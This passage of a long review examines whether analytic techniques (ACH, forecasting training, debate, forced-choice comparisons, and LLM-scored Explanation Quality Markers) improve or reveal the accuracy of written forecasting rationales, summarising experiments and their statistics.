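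Most of the ACH group did not follow the method to the end. Five analysts counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as step 5 requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment is still a fair test of what happens when an organisation teaches ACH, because these analysts had just taken the course and had the instructions in front of them, but it arguably did not test ACH as Heuer designed it. The UK Ministry of Defence's own handbook also departs from the official scoring rule, by having analysts add up scores for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The difference between the groups was also smaller than intended, since 14 of the 25 control analysts drew an ACH-style matrix without being asked.

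### The other experiments, and the defence of ACH

A critical review published in 2024 found seven articles on ACH, which describe six experiments. The review concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may do harm, although parts of it might help. It advised agencies not to require the method. One of the reviewers had co-written four of the seven articles, so the review is not an independent check of that work.

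Three of the six samples in the review included intelligence analysts (12, 50 and 7 of them), according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothes.is (2024). The largest samples were 227 and 147 Canadian citizens and 191 members of Dutch and Belgian law faculties. The reader suggests that Heuer's warnings about confirmation bias may already have reached the whole profession, which would leave ACH little to correct. In the experiment that included 12 experienced analysts, ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among the analysts, who showed less of it to begin with.

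The experiments also measured different things. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people six cases in which a graffiti writer was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vague, as in real police work, with phrases such as "highly likely" and informants of varying reliability. Using vague evidence addresses the complaint that the tribe task was too tidy, but it meant there were no correct probabilities to compare answers with. The researchers could only test whether people's answers were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence, and ACH gave no advantage on any of these tests. They also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users counted the same information twice by treating two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent.

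Some readings of the evidence are more favourable. Stephen Coulthart, an intelligence researcher, concluded in a 2017 review of structured techniques that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. The Federation of American Scientists' *rethinking intelligence analysis* (2006) cites a comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who found in 2000 that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Both predate the experiments with 50, 147, 191 and 227 people. Critics of Coulthart's conclusion reply that the older studies were very small, often lacked a proper control group and mostly measured confirmation bias instead of accuracy. The newer evidence seems stronger to me, mainly because of the random assignment and larger samples.

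Heuer offered another defence in a 2009 lecture, arguing that accuracy depends too much on changing circumstances and that the quality of the analysis is a better measure. This is a reasonable objection to judging a real assessment by one outcome. It has less force against the tribe experiment, which compared analysts' estimates with the correct probabilities, so luck could not affect the results.

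Heuer also recommends ACH for controversial issues because it leaves an "audit trail" of what the analyst considered. A manager can ask why a piece of evidence in the matrix was rated −2, which is hard to do with an intuition. Even if ACH doesn't improve accuracy, the audit trail is useful as long as the analyst's conclusion came from the matrix. For nine of the 25 ACH users, the conclusion did not match the matrix, so an auditor could spend a long time checking reasoning that the analyst had not followed. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence.

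Studies of finished intelligence products have a similar limit. Researchers reviewing structured techniques for RAND, an American think tank, examined 63 products from 2013 and 2014. Such a review can describe how analysts use the techniques, but testing whether they improve accuracy requires known answers and a comparison group.

### Two techniques that improved the reasoning

Some structured techniques are less rigid than ACH. TRACE, a web application, supports reasoning without imposing a fixed order of steps. Its developers ran an experiment with American online workers who had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants worked unaided, used TRACE, or used a technique with a fixed sequence of steps. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning. The fixed-sequence technique resembled ACH, but it had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses, so its weaker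 result is not direct evidence against ACH.

The SWARM project, whose graders appeared in the previous section, combined a technique called Contending Analyses with an online platform where groups reason together and draft a report. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) describes the project's main test, in which professional analysts wrote some reports on the platform and others with their organisations' normal tools. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on quality of reasoning, so a randomly chosen platform report would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time.

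Both teams measured the quality of the reasoning. As with the Norland assessment, better marks don't necessarily mean a more accurate forecast. The ACH users did more of what a grader would reward but were no more accurate. The SWARM result also combines the effects of the technique and of working in a group. Group work may have helped more than the technique did, and a comparison with ordinary working methods can't separate the two.

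### An hour of training

The most encouraging evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored competitions with 100 to 150 questions a year on world events, such as whether Russia would test a certain missile by a given date. One competitor, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. The training took no more than about an hour and gave forecasters principles to draw on, but no fixed sequence of steps.

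The first year had two courses. One taught probability, including base rates and averaging several estimates. The other taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already did. Later courses combined the two. The Brier scores below use the original scale from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as on the scale from 0 to 1.

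| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions people chose, and all were statistically significant. But the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so the results partly reflect who stayed. Returning forecasters also kept their original condition, so the four years are not independent experiments. Among newcomers in the last three years, the trained group did better each year, but the difference was never statistically significant.

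By the third year the course had grown into a checklist with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, which Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, describe in its final form:

- Comparison classes: find similar cases and work out how often the event happens.
- Hunt for information.
- Adjust forecasts as news arrives and time passes.
- Mathematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
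- Post-mortems: review past mistakes and successes.
- Select where to put your effort.
- Know the power players, their goals and their limits.
- Norms and protocols: learn the rules that institutions follow.
- Other perspectives: look beyond governments, for example to popular movements.
- Wildcards: remember that some events are unpredictable.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy. Post-mortems and considering other perspectives were linked to worse accuracy, but people usually write post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly, so the error probably led to the post-mortem. These are correlations across forecasts, and only the course as a whole was tested in a randomised experiment.

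### Rewarding the process or the result

Chang and colleagues tested whether grading forecasters on their reasoning would improve their forecasts further, using 1,850 people in the tournament's fourth year. Everyone in the main experiment took the CHAMPS KNOW course. The researchers then told some that only their accuracy would count, some that only the quality of their process would count, and some that each would count for half.

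Half of the process grade came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the written justifications from one to five for usefulness and application of the principles. On average, about eleven people rated each justification, without seeing the forecast.

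The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages over 135 questions, on the scale from 0 to 2. The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the group accountable for process 0.330. The gap between the process and outcome groups was 0.23 standard deviations and grew over the ten months. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller and disappeared on one of the two accuracy measures.

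The grade had some criterion validity, in the sense set out earlier, because forecasters whose justifications got higher ratings were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. Forecasters who reported using more of the principles were also more accurate. But rewarding forecasters for their grades produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding them for accuracy. This may be partly because of what earned high ratings. The process group's justifications scored higher, but the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for length and the number of principles the forecasters had ticked.

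Grading the process made people more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts after reading 10.6% of the process group's justifications, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. These changes usually improved accuracy, but those prompted by the process group didn't improve it more than others did. Grading the process could still be useful to an organisation that wants its members to learn from one another, because more readers made a helpful change.

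None of this shows that process grading is worse than no grading. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, far behind all the others, but those forecasters had no training and the researchers had not randomly assigned them from the same pool. For the health ministry's fifteen-year question, nobody can reward accuracy in time. Chang also reports in the dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made performance worse.

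### Why did training help where ACH did not?

What each method taught may be part of the answer. ACH ends with a ranking and includes no guidance on turning it into a probability, while the forecasting courses dealt with probabilities from the start. Even the scenario course taught that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to 100%, the rule that the ACH users broke most badly. CHAMPS KNOW also begins with base rates, whereas ACH has no step for them, and only three of the 25 ACH users took them into account.

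Practice may also explain the difference. The tournament forecasters answered dozens of questions over months and saw how they turned out, while the analysts used ACH on one problem soon after learning it. In the first and third years, some of the benefit of training came from trained forecasters making more forecasts per question. The course may have worked partly by getting people to revisit their forecasts, which reflects effort as much as method.

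The flexibility of the advice could also matter, as the TRACE result suggests. A forecaster can ignore the principles that don't fit a question, but an analyst who follows ACH has to apply its scoring rule even when the rule discards the best evidence.

The scenario course resembled existing intelligence training and did just as well as the probability course, so it would be too simple to conclude that probability training works and intelligence tradecraft doesn't. Training also doesn't help on every measure. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts of people accountable for outcomes, the trained group scored 0.277 and the untrained group 0.269, which is no real difference. Averaging cancels many individual errors, which may be the same ones that training corrects. A direct comparison would randomly assign tournament forecasters to learn ACH, CHAMPS KNOW or nothing, and none of the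 six ACH experiments did this.

There is less reason to expect such gains from telling an AI system which method to follow. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested more than thirty prompts, including instructions to start from a base rate, consider several reference classes or imagine that the forecast had failed. Only two changed accuracy significantly compared with a plain prompt, and both reduced it. One of these, which told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, worsened its Brier score by about 0.03. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Developers still give language models methods from intelligence analysis. For example, *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, includes ACH among its analytical skills. ACH may be better suited to generating hypotheses than to weighing them, since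 its scoring rule applies only once the list is complete.

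## Can readers tell which of two arguments reached the right answer?

If good reasoning leads to accurate answers, someone who reads two rationales for the same problem should tend to prefer the one with the more accurate answer. Researchers can test this with problems whose answers they already know. They show a reader two rationales without the correct answer and ask which is better justified. A reader who guesses will pick the more accurate one half the time.

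Psychologists call having to pick one of two arguments a forced choice, because the reader can't declare a draw. A strict grader and a lenient one may give the same report 1 and 3 out of 3 and still agree that it is better than another report, so comparisons avoid some of the disagreement that rating scales produce. Comparisons may also reduce people's tendency to accept an argument as valid more readily when they believe its conclusion. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no sign of this bias in two experiments that asked which of two short logical arguments was valid.

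### Novices and experts

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to work from the SWARM project. Volunteers in 18 teams had 48 hours to solve 17 problems, which included answering logic questions, working out where a photograph was taken, and estimating the number of candies in a jar. The teams wrote 279 rationales, averaging 162 words.

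The researchers recruited 218 novice raters from an online marketplace for small tasks and gave them no training. Three novices judged each of 1,915 pairs. Six experts judged pairs from nine of the problems, with two experts on each pair. The experts had studied logic or the psychology of reasoning at postgraduate level and had graded logic coursework. Pairs in which the two answers were equally accurate did not count towards the score.

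Novices chose the rationale with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and experts 74.4%. The gap is partly due to the two groups judging different sets of problems. On the rationales both groups judged, the figures were 66% and 76%.

Two novices agreed on about 71% of pairs and two experts on about 81%, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy alone can't explain this much agreement, so the raters must also have shared preferences unrelated to which side was more accurate. If novices shared only a 62.2% chance of picking the more accurate side, two of them would agree just 53% of the time (0.622² + 0.378²), or about 59% after allowing for some problems being easier than others.

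An earlier conference paper on the same data, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), gives higher figures, 68% for novices and 78% for experts. It counts how often the majority of raters chose the more accurate side, whereas the journal version counts individual choices, and a majority cancels some individual mistakes. The two papers also seem to average differently. The conference figures equal the plain average over problems, while the journal figures appear to give more weight to problems with more scored pairs. Weighting the problems equally would raise the journal's figures to about 65% for novices and 81% for experts, so the averaging accounts for the whole difference for experts.

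### Where readers chose badly

The overall figures hide large differences between problems. These are some of the journal's results:

| Problem | Answers that were right | Novices chose the more accurate side | Experts chose the more accurate side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning 1 | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Document identification | 17% | 74% | Not tested |
| Candies in a jar | 23% | 51% | Not tested |
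| Critical reasoning 1 | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Critical reasoning 2 | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Visual patterns | 94% | 98% | 93% |

The conference paper's majority method gives 45% for the experts on the Bayesian problem and 77% for the novices on document identification.

Readers may go wrong when the right answer is rare or counterintuitive, and the Bayesian problem fits this explanation. A person is drawn at random from two groups of 100. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. If the person has no licence, how likely are they to be from group A? There are 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team explained this in a few plain sentences. Another stated Bayes' theorem, defined its symbols and arrived at 25%, because it had worked out the answer for somebody who *does* have a licence. A reader who is impressed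 by formulas could easily prefer the second team's argument.

Document identification, in which teams had to find the source of a text, doesn't fit this pattern, because right answers were almost as rare but the novices chose well. Neither does the second critical reasoning problem, which most teams got right, but where the novices still preferred the wrong side almost two-thirds of the time.

Two of these results are less informative than they look because of how the researchers scored the problems. They scored answers to the Bayesian problem by degree of accuracy. If 7% means that one of its 15 rationales was fully correct, only 14 of the 105 possible pairs included it, and the rest compared two wrong answers. The 44% is therefore weak evidence about whether experts can recognise a correct argument. On the second critical reasoning problem, only about two of the 13 rationales can have been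 wrong, so every scored pair included one of those two. A single persuasive wrong answer could have produced most of the 36%.

Across all 17 problems, the share of right answers correlates only weakly (about 0.29) with how often novices chose well. For experts, the correlation across their nine problems is 0.93, or about 0.8 without the Bayesian problem. So difficulty mattered for the experts, although nine problems is a small sample. Perhaps they judged best on the problems they could easily solve themselves.

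Other experiments show that people can recognise that a counterintuitive answer is right when somebody explains it well. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Each student answered and then read one argument by an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 45% of cases, and no student switched from right to wrong.

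The researchers had picked sound arguments for the correct side, so readers were more likely to succeed than with a random pair of rationales, but participants still kept more than half of their wrong answers after getting a sound argument. In *Argumentation and the diffusion of counter-intuitive beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but hardly or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

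Whether the writer can demonstrate that an answer is right may matter more than rarity. A team that has found the source of a document can point to it, while one estimating the number of candies in a jar can only describe how it guessed. On the candy question, the novices' choices were no better than chance.

### Why readers preferred larger teams

Raters favoured rationales from larger teams, although they did not know how many people had worked on each one. Novices chose a 21-person team's rationale over a five-person team's an estimated 82% of the time, and experts did so 85% of the time. Marcoci and colleagues had expected this, because a larger team is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. One photograph showed São Paulo, and a member who recognised the city's phone booths could convince everyone else with a link to Google Street View.

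Accuracy alone, though, would not explain why novices were so much better at spotting a large team's work than at spotting a more accurate answer. They may have noticed signs of effort, such as more detail or fewer loose ends. There were also only four teams of each of these two sizes, and many members were idle, so a few inactive small teams could have affected the result. Across the 148 rationales that both groups rated, team size had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy but only 0.16 with the experts' preferences and 0.18 with the novices', which suggests that neither group had a strong general preference for large teams.

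### Using fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair soon becomes a lot of work, because *n* rationales make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 rationales and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues tested a sorting method called an AVL tree. Raters first compare a new rationale with one near the middle of the ranking. If they prefer the new one, they compare it with one near the middle of the top half, and so on until they find its place. Even with three raters for each comparison, ranking 100 rationales this way takes about 1,993 judgments, and ranking 1,000 takes about 29,897.

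The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would also beat C. This held for 90% of trios judged by experts and 74% of those judged by novices. Coin tosses would produce consistent results in 75% of trios, so the novice figure may mean very little, depending on how the researchers counted. With three novices per comparison, the sorted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all pairs. The correlation fell to 0.58 with one novice and 0.47 with one expert, because a single bad choice early in the sort can put a rationale in the wrong half permanently. These correlations measure how well sorting reproduces the raters' preferences, including their mistakes.

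The researchers also tried to assess the rationales without raters. They measured 121 language features in each of the 148 rationales, such as emotional words, pronouns and signs of weighing different perspectives. They then used a form of regression that keeps only the few features that predict best, fitting one model to predict accuracy and two others to predict the experts' or the novices' choices. All three models kept a measure of comparison language, taken from research on forecasting, that includes words such as "last", "average" and "than".

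On new rationales for problems already in the training data, the models predicted accuracy better than word count did, which had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy. On new problems, they struggled to match word count. The version trained on accuracy did worst, probably because it had learned features peculiar to certain problems, such as words about money and ethnicity. A health ministry could have the same trouble if it trained such a model on old election forecasts and then used it on forecasts about pandemics.

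### Checking an answer and grading an argument

A reader can choose between the 67% and 25% rationales in two ways. One is to solve the problem and pick the team that wrote 67%, without following either argument. The other is to go through the arguments and find the step where one of them fails. Both count as success in a forced-choice study, but only the second involves judging the reasoning.

The raters in Marcoci and colleagues' study could have chosen between arguments by looking for a known answer or by picking the text that looked more thorough. They saw the teams' answers along with the arguments, and they had already read both rationales in most pairs. The median choice took novices about 9 seconds and experts about 14, which is enough time for either method.

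Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, separated the two skills by using maths solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, left out a fact the solution needed, or replaced the argument with a circular one. A grader who checks only the answer will give these solutions full marks. Among 195 people, 81% of attempts to solve such problems were correct. People recognised flawed solutions as flawed 75% of the time, so they were evidently reading the reasoning as well as the answer.

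AI models showed a much larger gap. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but GPT-5 caught only 52% of the flawed solutions, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, caught 83%. Models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched and excused flaws in the argument. In one example, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that cited a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Some of the flaws are debatable, since a missing step may be a matter of style, and people were close to chance on those too. But the experiment shows that a model can be good at checking answers without being good at grading arguments.

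Nobody can check the answer to the ministry's question about a pandemic before 2041. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right probably can't grade the reasoning reliably either, because following many steps is usually harder than judging one answer. Being unable to *produce* the answer is less of an obstacle. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), models solved 60 to 74% of problems alone but judged proposed answers correctly 76 to 91% of the time.

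### Readers who cannot solve the problem

Experiments on debate come closer to the ministry's position. Two people or AI models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the questions were about fictional stories that the judges could not read. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge helped little. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were AI models, and human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% when they heard from only one side. These judges did better than Marcoci and colleagues' experts, even though they could not work out the answer themselves.

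But they could rely on quotations. Most of their mistakes happened because the debater arguing for the correct answer didn't quote the decisive passage, and some because the answer was only implicit in the story. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), readers gave higher ratings to arguments for correct answers, but judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments. Ratings can therefore correlate with accuracy without helping anyone choose the right answer.

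In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked lay people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after AI models debated both sides. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028). The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it did not make the judges reliable. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct after the debate, a result that random guessing could also produce.

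All these problems had a right answer that someone could in principle demonstrate. Long-horizon judgments often don't, and for those the way an argument is presented may matter more. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* predicts that people will rely most on how confident a speaker sounds when arguments are hard to put into words. If the ministry receives one rationale for 12% and another for 30%, a careful reader may catch a miscount of past pandemics, or a calculation that answers the wrong question, like the 25% team's. If both rationales get the facts right and disagree only about how quickly vaccines will arrive, the reader may prefer the one that sounds more certain.

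## Do the features of a written rationale predict forecasting accuracy?

Forecasting tournaments provide thousands of written rationales that can be compared with outcomes, on questions whose answers nobody could look up at the time. One of the largest collections comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed, and most research uses the records of the winner, the Good Judgment Project, which tested its training courses during the tournament. Its forecasters wrote 424,764 rationales on 498 questions.

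Many of these rationales explain nothing. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times, and the ten most common short phrases account for about 175,000 rationales. Researchers therefore tend to keep only a forecaster's first rationale on each question, and only if it has at least ten words.

### What the early text studies counted

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The 500 most accurate forecasters wrote longer rationales than the 500 least accurate (69 words against 47). They also used more numbers, quoted more outside text, wrote more about the past and less about the present and future, used less emotional language and expressed more uncertainty. Language models trained only on the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time.

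The researchers then tried to spot good forecasters from their first rationale. Of the 100 people whom their best model ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half. When people were ranked by the Brier score of that same first forecast, 62 of the top 100 were in that half, compared with 50 expected by chance. One rationale therefore predicted a forecaster's accuracy about as well as one outcome did, though neither predicted it very well.

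Expressed uncertainty is hard to interpret. In a second dataset, Zong and colleagues compared the more and less accurate company earnings forecasts of 19 financial analysts, measuring each analyst against their own average. Here the more accurate forecasts contained *fewer* uncertain statements. The researchers suggest that good forecasters hedge more than other people, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. A grader who sees only one rationale can't tell whether its hedging reflects a careful writer or a weak forecast.

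In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) started from theories of good judgment and checked whether rationales used comparison classes, or similar past cases. For example, when a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch was in 2017, which gives a rough idea of how often such launches happen. The researchers also measured dialectical complexity, which is how much a forecaster weighs conflicting views ("however") instead of adding reasons for one side ("moreover").

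Software scored both features. The preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives these correlations with forecasters' accuracy:

| | ACE (1,948 yearly records) | 2019 tournament (485 online workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tentative words | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. They also predicted it consistently across both tournaments, while tentative words did not. In the last year of ACE, forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of the text.

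Part of these correlations may come from how the tournament grouped people. Superforecasters had training and worked in teams, and both were associated with better accuracy and different writing. A text feature can therefore predict accuracy just by indicating which group the writer was in.

### How Explanation Quality Markers work

Counting words is a crude way to detect reasoning. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, gave the job to a large language model (LLM). Their Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) are sixty reasoning patterns, each with a plain-language description. They include using statistics, attending to the time left, relying on gut feeling and oversimplifying. The method has five steps:

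1. The researchers wrote the sixty descriptions and predicted whether each pattern would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.
2. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, its resolution rules, the date, the forecast probability and the rationale. In a single response, the model scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clearly present).
3. They dropped ten patterns that were almost never present, which left fifty.
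4. They used a statistical method called LASSO to find the weights that best turn the fifty scores into one composite score.
5. They correlated the composite with accuracy, using only forecasts that had played no part in setting the weights.

Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. LASSO also charges a price for large weights. It minimises

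Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

where yᵢ is the accuracy of forecast *i*, xᵢⱼ is its score on pattern *j*, and bⱼ is the weight of that pattern. The number λ sets the price. A pattern that adds too little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero, and only 19 of the fifty patterns kept a weight in the model for single forecasts. When several patterns overlap, LASSO often keeps one and drops the others, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a pattern is irrelevant.

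The researchers measured the accuracy of both individual forecasts and forecasters. They scored each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from that of the local crowd (the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people), so a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. They scored each forecaster by averaging standardised scores over a season, and included only people who wrote rationales on at least ten questions.

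The main analysis covered 55,463 rationales on 368 yes-or-no questions. Scoring them cost about $400. The researchers registered the main hypotheses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

### One rationale, scored

In December 2013, an ACE forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The rationale began "Time is rapidly running to actually have the talks" and added that the US kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim had not yet shown any willingness to do. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues print this example without its scores. A grader might score some of the patterns like this:

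| Pattern | What the grader would notice | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and rationale align | The argument points towards "no", and so does 2% | 2 | 0.023 |
| Extreme confidence | The words claim no certainty, but 2% comes close | 0 or 1 | −0.019 |
| Inevitable or impossible | Nothing says that talks cannot happen | 0 | 0.011 |
| Simplification bias | Only two of the six governments appear | 1 | −0.005 |
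| Causal reasoning | It names an obstacle to the talks | 1 | −0.003 |
| Timing | The deadline is central to the argument | 2 | 0.001 |
| Statistical reasoning | There is no count of how often stalled talks resume | 0 | 0.001 |

These are the actual weights for single forecasts. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy, in Brier points, when the pattern's score rises by one standard deviation.

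If the forecaster had written the same words but put the chance at 60%, the alignment score would have fallen to 0 and the misalignment score would have risen to 2. The composite would have dropped even though the argument was the same. Nearly every rationale in ACE gets some credit for alignment, so alignment's weight, the largest in the model, mainly penalizes the few rationales whose probabilities don't match their arguments.

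### How closely the score tracks accuracy

The table gives the main correlations with accuracy. The older text measures are a composite of 122 features, including the two from 2022, made with the same LASSO procedure. Team Dynamics is a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Data | EQM composite | Older text measures | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 55,463 forecasts | 0.19 | 0.06 | |
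| ACE, 1,770 forecaster records | 0.51 | 0.39 | |
| ACE, 5,190 rated forecasts | 0.23 | | 0.07 |
| ACE, 141 rated forecasters | 0.50 | | 0.40 |
| Team Dynamics, 42,809 forecasts | 0.16 | | 0.19 |
| Team Dynamics, 2,221 forecasters | 0.46 | | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If grades and accuracy followed a bell curve, the forecast whose rationale had the higher composite would be the more accurate of two forecasts about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, it would be 67%. These percentages are rough because Brier scores don't follow a bell curve.

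Of the 36 individual patterns with a clear link to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the direction the researchers had predicted. The researchers drew many of the patterns from advice and studies that came out of ACE itself, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. One of the two exceptions was "wallowing in uncertainty", or complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. Forecasters who did this more were slightly more accurate.

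The scores don't depend much on which model does the grading. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, its composites correlated with accuracy at 0.15 per forecast and 0.54 per forecaster. But the scores do depend on whether the model grades all the patterns in one request. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, only about 60% of its scores matched the originals, and it found clear misalignment between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases. Researchers who use EQMs therefore need to include the full list of patterns in each request.

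Karvetski, Huang and colleagues trained the composite on one ACE season and tested it on the next. It was their best predictor of accuracy for single forecasts (0.16), just ahead of the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season (0.13) and far ahead of word count (0.03).

Past accuracy predicted forecasters' accuracy much better than EQMs did (0.70 against 0.55). The size of people's forecast updates predicted it about as well as EQMs (0.57), and people who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate. Both 0.70 and 0.55 probably partly reflect how active people were, because the researchers multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions that person had answered, and the EQM model also used the number of questions as an input.

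If the health ministry can get a track record, it should therefore prefer that to a graded rationale. But EQMs need only the rationale, so they work for a forecaster, or in principle an AI system, with no track record.

### Why the figures for forecasters are higher

Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the luck, as in the earlier example of forecasters A and B. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 4% of the variation in the scores of single forecasts, and a grade correlates with skill at 0.7. The correlation between the grade and a forecaster's average accuracy over *n* forecasts is then

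0.7 × √(0.04*n* / (1 + 0.04(*n* − 1))).

With one forecast this comes to 0.14, and with thirty it comes to 0.52. These inputs are invented, but they show that a grader whose insight stays the same can produce figures close to the 0.19 and 0.51 that the researchers found. Averaging the rationale scores also raises the correlation, because a forecaster's average score over thirty rationales is more reliable than the score of one.

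The forecaster-level figure also reflects more than reasoning, because it includes the benefit of updating forecasts while a question is open. The forecast-level figure covers only the first forecast. This difference shows in rationale length, which had almost no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts (below 0.01) but correlated at 0.24 with the accuracy of forecasters. Diligent people may both write more and update more, without their longer rationales being any better than their shorter ones.

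The forecaster model gives one of its largest positive weights to agreeing with a teammate. Only people on teams can do that, and teams in ACE were more accurate than people working alone, so the weight may partly reflect team membership. But team membership can't explain most of the result, because the correlation was still 0.46 in Team Dynamics, where people wrote their rationales before they had any contact with a team.

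If the ministry has only the one rationale an AI system submitted for its 12% forecast of a pandemic, the figure for single forecasts is the relevant one. The forecaster-level figure is a better guide when the ministry is choosing between two systems and can collect fifty rationales from each, provided that the results carry over from people to AI.

### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

The composite score predicted accuracy mainly at the low end. When Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the ACE forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy changed little above that, improving by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

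Some of this comes from the way Brier scores work, which gives forecasts much more room to be worse than the crowd than to be better. If the crowd says 10% and the true chance is 10%, nobody can beat the crowd on average, and someone who says 60% will do worse by an average of 0.25, the square of the 50-point error.

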